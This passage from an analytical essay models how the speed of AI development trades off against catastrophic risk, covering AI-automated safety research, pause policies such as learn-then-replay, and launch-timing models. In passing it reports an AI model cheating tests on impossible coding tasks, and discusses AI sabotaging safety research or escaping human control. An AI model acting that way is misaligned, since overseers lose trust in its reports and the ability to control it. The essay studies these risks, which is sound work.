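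According to passages that 2PM quotes from the paper, the best growth rate can be finite if a hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then lowers state risk but raises transition risk. The best rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simple calculation shows how high the best rate might be. Suppose the hazard rate has a part h that does not depend on speed and a part c × v^ζ that does. The risk at each level is h/v + c × v^(ζ−1). When ζ is above 1, this is lowest at the speed where

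state hazard = (ζ − 1) × transition hazard

With ζ = 2, society should speed up while living with existing technology is more dangerous than making new advances, and slow down when the reverse is true. If the two dangers are equal, the present speed is best, and doubling or halving it raises total risk by 25 percent.

| Current state hazard compared with transition hazard | Best speed if ζ = 1.2 | Best speed if ζ = 2 |
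|---|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 24 times the present speed | 3 times |
| Equal | 3.8 times | the present speed |
| One ninth | 0.61 times | 0.33 times |
| One hundredth | 0.08 times | 0.1 times |

The growth rate that minimises risk can therefore be positive and still be far below the present rate. If state hazard is a hundredth of transition hazard, the best speed is about a tenth of the present one, or slightly less. The claim that the rate "may easily be high" holds only if state risk is substantial or ζ is close to 1 or below, and there is very little evidence about ζ.

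The calculation also assumes that a slower society gets no extra protection from the passage of time. If it does get such protection, the best growth rate can be zero even when existing technology is dangerous. In the calendar-time example, all of the danger is state risk, yet survival is most likely when capability does not grow. The usual argument that stagnation guarantees catastrophe does not apply in this example because existing technology becomes safe over time.

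### AI alone and technology in general

These results support speeding up technology as a whole more than they support speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their main result applies only to faster movement along the existing path. Subsidising a risky technology so that it arrives earlier does not necessarily lower risk if protective technologies arrive no sooner than before. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

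Faster AI development is usually an unbalanced acceleration in this sense. Laws, international agreements and defences against engineered diseases might not arrive any sooner if a laboratory trained its next model a year early. Trammell's current research on this problem examines how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect catastrophic risk, according to his staff profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

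One reply is that AI will soon be hard to separate from technology in general. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that AI able to replace human labour would eventually drive the vast majority of innovation. Stopping AI would then be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too.

That is a good argument against assuming that a long halt has few downsides, and it gives some reason to expect AI to bring protective technologies sooner. But it does not show that protection would arrive as early, relative to the dangers, as it would have otherwise. AI that sped up every field of research could still speed up weapons design tenfold and the passage of safety laws hardly at all.

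The distinction also affects which dangers count as state risk. As in Jones's one-time gamble, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens count only if AI would reduce the danger from them. Suppose these older dangers carry a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, AI development carries a transition hazard of 1 percent, and ζ is 2. If AI would end the older dangers, the risk-minimising speed is about a third of the present speed. If AI would leave them unchanged, only the state risk from AI itself counts. If that risk is 0.01 percent a year, the risk-minimising speed is a tenth of the present speed.

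Gan applies the same accounting to AI alone, with transition risk at any moment proportional to speed (ζ = 1). Slowing down then leaves total transition risk unchanged and adds months of state risk. If safety research achieves nothing, extending the takeoff from 18 to 30 months by limiting computing power for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The same slowdown can lower risk if safety research is productive enough, because the laboratory has more time to learn before it reaches each level.

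In such a model, speed alone cannot remove most of the danger. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, state and transition risk contribute equally to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If protection at each level stayed the same, doubling the speed would lower that chance to 65 percent. Even an instantaneous takeoff would leave it at 50 percent, because all of the transition risk would remain. In practice, protection would probably be worse, since an instantaneous takeoff would leave no time for safety research during it.

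## Safety research that improves as AI improves

A very fast takeoff leaves people little time for safety research, but AI systems could do much of that research. Faster capability growth would then speed up safety research as well as increase the danger, and calendar time would matter less.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues in detail for aiming to build an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building such a system is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. So if people could solve the whole problem unaided, they could build the automated researcher first and finish much faster with its help. Carlsmith also expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of expert-level alignment research. Developers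 would then probably have a capable enough researcher for some time before losing control, although they might fail to get good work out of it.

Better AI also gives safety researchers better models to study. Experiments on a weak model may reveal little about a stronger one, so researchers can work on some problems only once the stronger model exists. A laboratory can also learn about safety from models it has already deployed. Gan gives this as an example of learning that needs no dedicated computing power.

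### How much help is enough

The exponent η measures how much capability helps safety research. Adding it to the earlier equation gives

new safety knowledge per year = S^λ × B^φ × A^η

This extension is an illustration, and its thresholds and probabilities do not come from a published model. If effort grows at rate n and capability at rate g, the same steps as before show that the growth rate of safety knowledge settles at (λn + ηg)/(1−φ). In the long run, the hazard rate then grows at

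[a − bη/(1−φ)] × g − bλn/(1−φ)

The sign of the bracket determines how speed affects the trend. If bη is below a(1−φ), faster capability growth worsens the long-run trend of the hazard rate. If the two are equal, speed has no effect on the trend, and if bη is larger, faster growth improves it. Below the threshold, the safe speed limit is

bλn / (a(1−φ) − bη)

The table uses the same values as before: a and b are 1, φ and λ are one half, and safety effort grows 20 percent a year.

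| η | Extra safety output from doubling capability | Safe speed limit | Hazard trend if capability grows 10% a year | Hazard trend if capability grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% a year | falls 10% a year | rises 30% a year |
| 0.25 | 19% | 40% | falls 15% | rises 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | no limit | falls 20% | falls 20% |
| 0.75 | 68% | no limit | falls 25% | falls 45% |

Safety research has decreasing returns to both effort and past knowledge in every row, but a moderate amount of help from AI is still enough to remove the speed limit. The threshold for η rises as past discoveries help less, from 0.1 when φ is 0.9 to 1 when φ is 0 and 2 when φ is −1. If φ is 1, any positive η is enough.

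The threshold does not depend on the units of capability. A different scale would multiply a and η by the same factor, so the comparison between bη and a(1−φ) would not change.

With a fixed number of safety researchers, the speed limit is still zero below the threshold. Above the threshold, better AI can substitute for hiring more researchers. At η = 0.75, the hazard rate eventually falls half as fast as capability grows.

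### The trade-off that remains

These are long-run trends, and safety knowledge takes time to speed up. Suppose it starts out growing 20 percent a year and the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year. The total chance of catastrophe is then:

| η | Capability stands still | Capability grows 30% a year | Capability grows 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | certain | certain |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 4.7% | certain |
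| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

At η = 0.5, the trade-off between speed and safety disappears from the long-run trend but still affects total risk. If capability grows 100 percent a year, the hazard rate rises for about five years, to 0.85 percent, before safety knowledge grows fast enough to lower it. Capability growth of 30 percent a year becomes as safe as no growth only when η is about 1.4, nearly three times the threshold of 0.5.

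Even so, help from AI greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. At 30 percent growth, raising η from 0 to 0.5 lowers that risk from 100 percent to 1.4 percent.

### Why η may change

The value of η probably varies with how much of the research AI can do, although treating it as constant is convenient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest a way to estimate AI's contribution to capability research. They measure effective AI researchers as computing power times a power of capability. If a laboratory chooses its inputs to minimise costs, a 1 percent increase in effective AI researchers raises total research effort by 1 percent times AI's share of research spending.

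The same reasoning gives a rough value of η for safety. Suppose λ is one half and doubling capability doubles the number of effective AI researchers. If AI accounts for a tenth of spending on safety research, η from this source is 0.05. If AI accounts for all of it, η is 0.5, the threshold in the example. Having better models to study would raise both figures.

This gives some reason to expect η to rise as automation spreads, but η could also stall if safety research needs human judgement at some step. A laboratory with abundant AI labour may then spend a growing share of its budget on the people who provide that judgement.

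### Research fields that speed each other up

Advances in one research field can help others enough to overcome diminishing returns within each field. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an innovation network, in which discoveries in one field raise research productivity in others. For example, better software could speed up chip design, and better chips could then speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

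The exact condition for progress to accelerate without growth in outside inputs is that the dominant eigenvalue of a table of elasticities is above 1. Each entry in the table gives the percentage by which progress in one field rises when knowledge in that field or another rises by 1 percent. The dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of the feedback loops.

Suppose two fields each have an elasticity of 0.8 to their own past knowledge. With constant effort, progress in either field alone would slow in percentage terms. If each field also helps the other with an elasticity of 0.3, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and both accelerate. If only one field helps the other, the dominant eigenvalue stays at 0.8 and neither can accelerate for long.

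In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

Their paper is about economic growth, and applying it to safety goes beyond its conclusions. If safety research were one of the sectors, it could accelerate along with the others despite its own steep diminishing returns. But capability research might accelerate without any help from safety research, which would then need more help from capability research to keep up.

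Suppose the combined loops within capability research have a strength of 1.2. Each 1 percent increase in capability then raises the growth rate of capability by 0.2 percent. For safety knowledge to accelerate in step, with constant effort, it has to satisfy

(1 − φ) × growth of safety knowledge = (η − 0.2) × growth of capability

When φ is 0.5 and a and b are both 1, the hazard rate falls during the explosion only if η is above 0.7, compared with 0.5 under steady growth. If η is below 0.2, capability becomes infinite in the equations while safety knowledge stays finite. Real capability would reach some limit first, but safety could fall very far behind before then.

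It is uncertain whether capability research has reached this point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on a standard capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. In September 2026, they roughly estimated this productivity increase at 9 percent and rising. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a later stage, when AI does all AI research, and finds that better software alone could plausibly sustain the acceleration. It therefore recommends putting strong safeguards in place before that stage.

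### If AI automates capability research first

The optimistic case holds only if AI helps safety research enough, and soon enough. The scenarios Carlsmith finds most frightening are those in which AI massively speeds up capability research while safety still depends on slow, scarce human labour.

A made-up example, with a and b both equal to 1, shows how such a lag could increase risk. At first, capability and safety knowledge both grow 20 percent a year, and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. Automation then raises capability growth to 100 percent a year. Safety knowledge keeps growing at 20 percent until AI can automate safety research too, then grows at 150 percent and catches up.

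| Lag before AI automates safety research | Peak hazard rate | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% a year | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 years | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 5.5% | 16% |
| 7 years | 27% | 58% |

In every row, safety research is eventually the faster field and the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, but each extra year of lag multiplies the peak hazard by 2.2. This danger could not be detected from the long-run value of η, however high it was.

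The lag may be longest in a middle period. Before AI can do much research on its own, progress in both safety and capabilities depends largely on people, so neither can get far ahead. Very advanced AI might be good at every kind of research, which would let developers decide how much safety work to do. In between, AI may be superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others, and it could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe while the methods for controlling it are still immature. There are reasons to expect safety to fall behind in this period, although it could instead advance faster.

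Safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, mainly because its results are harder to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the tests available in each field. A company can judge an AI's capabilities research by benchmarks and eventually by profits. But nobody can safely test an alignment method by releasing a superintelligence and correcting the method after a catastrophe. Safety researchers have to use indirect tests, as drug developers do when they test on cells in a dish, and these may not measure what matters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure.

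Competition could lengthen the lag. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), fierce competition gives developers an incentive to put most human and AI labour into capability. If AI doubles a laboratory's research labour and the whole increase goes to capability, safety effort does not grow, even if the AI would have been good at safety research.

There are also reasons to expect a short lag. Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of judging research slows the automation of capability work too, and that companies have a strong commercial interest in overcoming it. Cunningham and colleagues think capability research may also run short of computing power for experiments. Theoretical safety research needs fewer experiments, so extra AI labour might help it more.

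Acceleration might also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising algorithms, coding and much of mathematics, but more slowly at other tasks. That would be bad for the parts of safety research that depend on judgement. It would be less alarming if AI also needed broad abilities to escape human control, because that danger would then grow more slowly.

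The note for the institute's team points out that the speeds of alignment and capabilities research are hard to compare directly, because progress in the two fields has no common unit and one may need much more research than the other. Safety depends on whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI reaches that level.

### Errors that reviewers miss

AI could produce safety research quickly and still provide little protection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this concern. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess the safety of the next, and argues that the assessments could be convincing but badly wrong even if the AI is not deliberately sabotaging the work.

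The argument concerns "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and especially those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what tests on today's models imply about a more capable successor, and combining many results that share assumptions. If five studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly clear it is about 0.03 percent. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 20 percent.

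Human research has these weaknesses too. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be worse in several respects:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that do not resemble human mistakes.
- Copies of one model share the same training, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
- The volume of research may hide links between results, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

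In the extended equation, a constant share of bad research raises the hazard rate but doesn't change its long-run trend. If φ is one half and half of all safety results are worthless, safety knowledge eventually settles at a quarter of the level it would otherwise have reached, and the hazard rate is four times as high. A growing share of bad research is more serious because it lowers η. Suppose that each doubling of capability appears to make safety research 68 percent more productive, which corresponds to η = 0.75, but also cuts the share of sound results by 29 percent. The true η is then only 0.25, and the speed limit returns at 40 percent a year.

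Bowkis and colleagues give some reasons to expect the share to grow. More capable AI produces more elaborate work and has more ways to be misaligned, so reviewers have more to check. They also report that misleading behaviour already seems to get worse on harder tasks. For example, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. This is fairly weak evidence about safety research, since people can still catch most such errors.

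Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, with experiments that people can evaluate. He would automate that part first, then use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking it through. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on detecting deception or on how training generalises to new situations.

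The size of the gain depends on whether this second step works. Cunningham and colleagues use a formula for two algorithms that are both necessary, in which the costs of the two add up. If empirical knowledge, B₁, and conceptual knowledge, B₂, are both necessary for safety, the same formula gives

1/B = 1/B₁ + 1/B₂

Starting from equal amounts of empirical and conceptual knowledge, ten times as much empirical knowledge raises safety knowledge by only 82 percent, and an unlimited amount only doubles it. If only empirical knowledge grows, conceptual knowledge becomes the bottleneck and η falls towards zero. If empirical research also speeds up conceptual research, as Carlsmith hopes, no such ceiling applies. Bowkis and colleagues do not reject automation either, but they want AI trained to do the fuzzy tasks reliably first, and they regard the leading methods for this training as unproven.

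### Safety work that also advances capability

Safety research can help AI improve, too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as alignment research. Forethought lists it among the software advances that have made language models much more useful. Safety research can also bring forward a model's release if the developer has been holding it back until it seems safe enough.

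The extended equation can include this reverse spillover. Suppose each doubling of safety knowledge multiplies capability by 2^θ, in addition to the growth that capability research produces directly. Doubling safety knowledge then lowers the hazard rate by a factor of 2^(b−aθ) instead of 2^b. The fastest safe growth from direct capability research becomes

(b − aθ)λn / (a(1−φ) − bη)

With the same values as before, this gives:

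| Reverse spillover θ | Limit on direct capability growth, η = 0 | Limit on direct capability growth, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% a year | 40% a year |
| 0.2 | 16% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Without reverse spillover, help from AI raises the limit from 20 to 40 percent. The limit drops to 32 percent at θ = 0.2 and to 20 percent at θ = 0.5, the same as without help from AI. At θ = 1, safety research adds as much danger as it removes.

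The reverse spillover does not change the threshold for η, because total capability can still safely grow at up to 40 percent a year when η is 0.25. Safety research accounts for part of that growth, which leaves less room for direct capability research. The spillover also makes each extra unit of safety effort less effective. When θ is 0, quadrupling the number of safety researchers would eventually cut the hazard rate to 25 percent of what it would otherwise have been, but only to 29 percent when θ is 0.2.

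A developer can offset the spillover by slowing direct capability research if it knows the spillover exists. Gan finds that this knowledge can be valuable. He considers a regulator who must fix the shares of computing power before learning how safety research works, while limiting both the delay to AI progress and the services that customers lose. He compares the resulting chance of catastrophe with the chance a fully informed regulator could achieve with similarly simple rules.

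When safety work does not advance capability, ignorance causes a loss of at most 1.13 percentage points across 12 variants of the model. When it does, the loss is between 7.2 and 10.7 points. This spillover makes safety research less burdensome for the regulator, because it shortens delays and reduces the loss of services. An informed regulator would respond by doing more safety research, but an uninformed one would not. In one of Gan's main cases, knowing whether the spillover exists eliminates a worst-case loss of 5.9 points, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive does not reduce it.

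## What a pause buys when the productivity of safety research is unknown

By 2026, people who wanted to slow frontier AI were arguing about months of delay, while most growth models cover centuries. Gan describes two of their proposals. In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, listed four options for regulating the leading American laboratories:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power serving customers
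- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a lag, for example of nine months, on the models that laboratories use for their own AI research
- a cap on risk, for example a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

In September, Amodei argued that slower capability gains could buy a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

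A country that slows down also risks losing its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped moving. A regulator might therefore promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a regulator can meet both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The answer depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The regulator in the model has to set the rules before finding out.

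### A scenario built on judgements

A laboratory in the model divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and total computing power doubles every six months. Safety knowledge, which Gan writes as S (the letter that stood for research effort in earlier equations), multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). It grows each month by

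σ × [ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^q]

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety, s₀ is its usual value of 5 percent, and σ is what a month of research adds at that usual share. As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, q and ψ are both one half, where ψ is the fraction of learning that needs no dedicated computing power. If the laboratory moves all its computing power into safety research, the share rises twentyfold but learning becomes only 2.74 times as fast.

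The scenario takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, including the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The chance falls to about 40 percent under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These numbers are one group's judgements, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates.

These figures are enough to determine σ. The fall from 75 to 40 percent corresponds to a fall in total risk from 1.386 to 0.511. Gan represents the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual share and computing power held constant. The pause itself adds about 0.018 to total risk, so a year of research has to cut the rest from 1.386 to 0.493. To do that, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

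This is very fast progress. It compounds to a 64 percent reduction per year from only 5 percent of the laboratory's computing power.

### The minimum learning time

Without any safety knowledge, the final model of the takeoff would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. To do that, the laboratory needs an S of about 4.05, the natural logarithm of that factor, which equals about 5.8 halvings of the hazard.

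When all computing power goes to safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month. At that rate, one halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months. No pause, slowdown or reordering of the research can shorten this, because the laboratory needs the knowledge before it reaches the final model and cannot learn any faster.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the minimum learning time doubles from 17.2 to 34.4 months and the regulator has to break one of the promises. The regulator can keep all the promises only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Even that threshold is optimistic, because it assumes that no computing power goes to developing the final model or serving users.

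The result is sensitive to the judgement behind the fit. If the safety-case regime cut the chance of catastrophe only to 50 percent, with the ceiling unchanged, refitting Gan's equations would give a minimum learning time of about 22 months. At 60 percent it would be about 31 months, so no policy could keep both promises even if research were exactly as productive as the fit implies. Probably no one could confidently tell a 40 percent outcome from a 60 percent one in advance.

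Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent instead of 75. The dividing line stays at 0.57, but he tightens the ceiling in proportion each time. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month and the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the minimum learning time would be only about 6 months. People who think AI is much less dangerous can therefore expect to meet a given ceiling easily, though they may also want a stricter one.

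### Other returns to safety effort

The exponent q determines what happens when a laboratory spends far more on safety than it does now. Gan reports results for q = 0.5. The other rows below come from a separate calculation using his formulas, which holds the ceiling and all other parameters fixed. The fitted value of σ does not change with q, because σ is fitted to a regime in which safety research keeps its usual share.

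| q | Speed of learning with all computing power on safety | Minimum learning time | Lowest productivity at which any policy could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 times the usual speed | 30.2 months | 1.01 of the fitted value |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 5.2 times | 9.0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 10.5 times | 4.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 45 times | 1.0 | 0.03 |

At q = 0.25, the learning time is slightly longer than the 30 months allowed. With constant returns it is less than five months, and with increasing returns it is about one month. At today's 5 percent share, safety research achieves exactly the same amount in all five rows, so a regulator could not determine which row applies by measuring the productivity of current research, however carefully.

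The exponent q also affects whether a short, intense effort can replace a long, modest one. If total computing power stays constant, devoting all of it to safety for one month uses as much as devoting the usual 5 percent for 20 months. Counting only the learning that requires dedicated computing power, the intense month produces less than a quarter as much as the 20 months when q is 0.5, the same amount when q is 1, and about 4.5 times as much when q is 1.5. Strongly diminishing returns are therefore a reason to start safety research early and sustain it.

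Two other assumptions matter about as much as q. One is the share of learning that needs no dedicated computing power. If that share were 90 percent instead of half, the minimum learning time at q = 0.5 would be about 35 months, because a laboratory can't speed up learning that comes mostly from experience.

The other assumption is that every halving of the hazard is as easy as the last. If the first halving took 2.9 months and each later one took 10 percent longer than the one before, the total would be about 22 months. If each took 25 percent longer, the total would be about 32 months, and the promises would fail at the fitted productivity. Diminishing returns like these seem quite likely, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

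### Learning first, then developing

The minimum learning time can only rule promises out, so Gan constructs a policy he calls learn-then-replay to show that some promises are feasible. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its models. It then follows the original 18-month development path one year late.

Computing power quadruples during the year of learning, so in the second stage the laboratory needs only one eighth of its total, instead of one half, to repeat the original path. It puts the other seven eighths into safety research. Both promises hold under this policy as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not establish whether any policy works.

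Most of that gap comes from transition risk. The minimum learning time includes only the danger of operating the final model. A laboratory developing at full pace also faces an equal danger from the last advance, so it must halve the danger one more time.

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Full speed carries a 75 percent chance at the fitted productivity, and a higher one if research is less productive. The risk under learn-then-replay is low because the monthly hazard stays far below its ceiling of 0.0492 for most of the takeoff. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent.

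The price is high for customers, who receive nothing until month 30. Gan puts their loss at 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. A regulator with better evidence can impose a cheaper version:

| What the regulator can rule out | Months of learning | Service value lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
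| Productivity below 0.69 of the fitted value | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Productivity below the fitted value | 7.5 | 4.1% | 8% |

If productivity equals the fitted value, the more expensive policy leaves a risk of only 2 percent. The cheaper policy saves customers money partly by accepting a higher risk.

The policy assumes that computing power grows 32-fold over the 30 months, but the laboratory serves no customers during that time, and it is unclear who would pay for the growth. The conclusion still holds if this assumption is moderately weakened. If computing power did not grow during the year of learning and then grew as usual, the same formulas would give a required productivity of about 0.78 instead of 0.69.

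Losing early knowledge would be more serious. In the main scenario, everything researchers learn from the first model protects equally well against the last. If half the knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff, the required productivity rises to 1.07, and learn-then-replay fails at the fitted value. Methods that work on today's models may well stop working on very different successors, so the assumption that knowledge lasts is probably the weakest point in the case for learning first.

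### If research is weaker than expected

When the productivity of safety research is unknown, a regulator cannot guarantee both a ceiling on risk and the length of a pause. If it fixes the ceiling, the delay grows as productivity falls. Gan simulates a rule under which the laboratory slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and finds a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes the length of the pause, the dates are certain but the risk depends on how productive the research is.

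Gan also compares rules that each delay development by no more than a year. For every level of productivity he rescales the underlying danger so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The entries are the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points:

| Productivity, compared with the fitted value | Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | Pause, with all computing power serving customers | Slowing down at a ceiling |
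|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 21 | 6 | −24 |
| One half | 35 | 8 | −21 |
| Equal | 55 | 12 | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 66 | 17 | 60 |

The ceiling performs badly when research is weak because it delays development late in the takeoff, when models are already dangerous. The hazard is lower each month but lasts longer. A regulator that adopted a ceiling because it distrusted safety research could therefore raise total risk.

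This is an argument against slowing down late, not against ceilings in general, since learn-then-replay also respects a ceiling. One kind of pause is much more valuable than the other, and it lowers risk substantially even when research is only a quarter as productive as expected. It is a separate question whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research.

### The value of another month

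A month of waiting is worthwhile if the safety gained exceeds the danger of waiting. In Gan's model, for a pause after which development continues along the same path, that means

safety knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead > hazard during the month

At the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual share, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119. The right side is only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. A month's pause therefore lowers total risk by about 0.117. By month 15.9 of the 18, a month's pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent.

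This reasoning favours an early pause, but better models may make safety research more productive. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which the freed research computing power goes to safety:

| Productivity at the end of takeoff, compared with the start | Knowledge that stays useful throughout | Best time to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts immediately | Fall in risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
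| The same | 100% | immediately | 60 points | 60 points |
| 3 times | 100% | immediately | 60 | 60 |
| The same | 50% | month 2.1 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 times | 50% | month 9.2 | 45 | 48 |

Tripling the productivity of research is not enough to justify waiting to start the pause. Capability rises slowly at first, so by month 12 research would be only about 38 percent more productive, while about 11 percent of the danger would already have passed. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then the gain is 3 percentage points, so the start date matters much less than whether the pause happens.

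A ceiling on the hazard further restricts when the pause can start. In the last row of the table, a ceiling of 0.15 a month allows it to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. A year of research in an earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later pause starts after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling. At the scenario's own ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works for this kind of pause.

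### What counts as the danger of waiting

Other models use the same comparison for a single decision, when to launch a superintelligent AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimal version that Damon Binder published in 2021. Waiting exposes humanity to a constant background hazard, δ, and launching carries a one-off risk, p, which safety research reduces. It is best to launch when the chance of success is rising by no more than δ per year in percentage terms. If p falls at a steady proportional rate r, that happens when

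p = δ / (δ + r)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, society should wait until the launch risk falls to about 0.9 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, this takes 29 years.

Bostrom reaches much shorter delays because he counts ordinary deaths as part of the danger of waiting. He considers only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that average to 1,400. The hazard of waiting is then 2.5 percent a year, 25 times as high as in the example above. With the same 10 percent annual safety progress, launching becomes worthwhile once the risk is below 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, it takes eight months to fall that far.

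His launch threshold is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. The thresholds below follow from this formula, and the waiting times come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Annual fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
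|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research is moderately productive, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. Someone who learns that safety research is less productive than expected may therefore want either a longer pause or none at all, depending on the starting point. With an initial risk of 50 percent, lowering annual progress from 50 to 10 percent lengthens the best delay from 3.9 to 9.4 years, and lowering it further to 1 percent reduces the best delay to zero.

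Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions about welfare. With an initial risk of 20 percent and annual progress of 10 percent, discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to zero.

The most controversial assumption is the exclusion of future generations. If the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, counting only people alive today would justify building it even with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says he set aside the question of what would be best for humanity's long-term survival, and that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Anyone who gives substantial weight to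 future people should use something closer to Binder's condition, and would usually wait much longer.

### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom then drops the unrealistic assumption that safety progresses at a constant rate. Before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers can only study weaker systems, and he assumes their work reduces the eventual launch risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once developers have a system they could deploy, researchers can test it and use its abilities to help them. Progress speeds up sharply, then slows as they run out of easier problems.

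In his first scenario, AGI is available immediately and a pause passes through four stages. The last column follows from his assumed rates:

| Stage of the pause | Length | Fall in risk per year | Fall in risk from another month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 9.5% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 0.4% |
| Fourth | unlimited | 2% | 0.2% |

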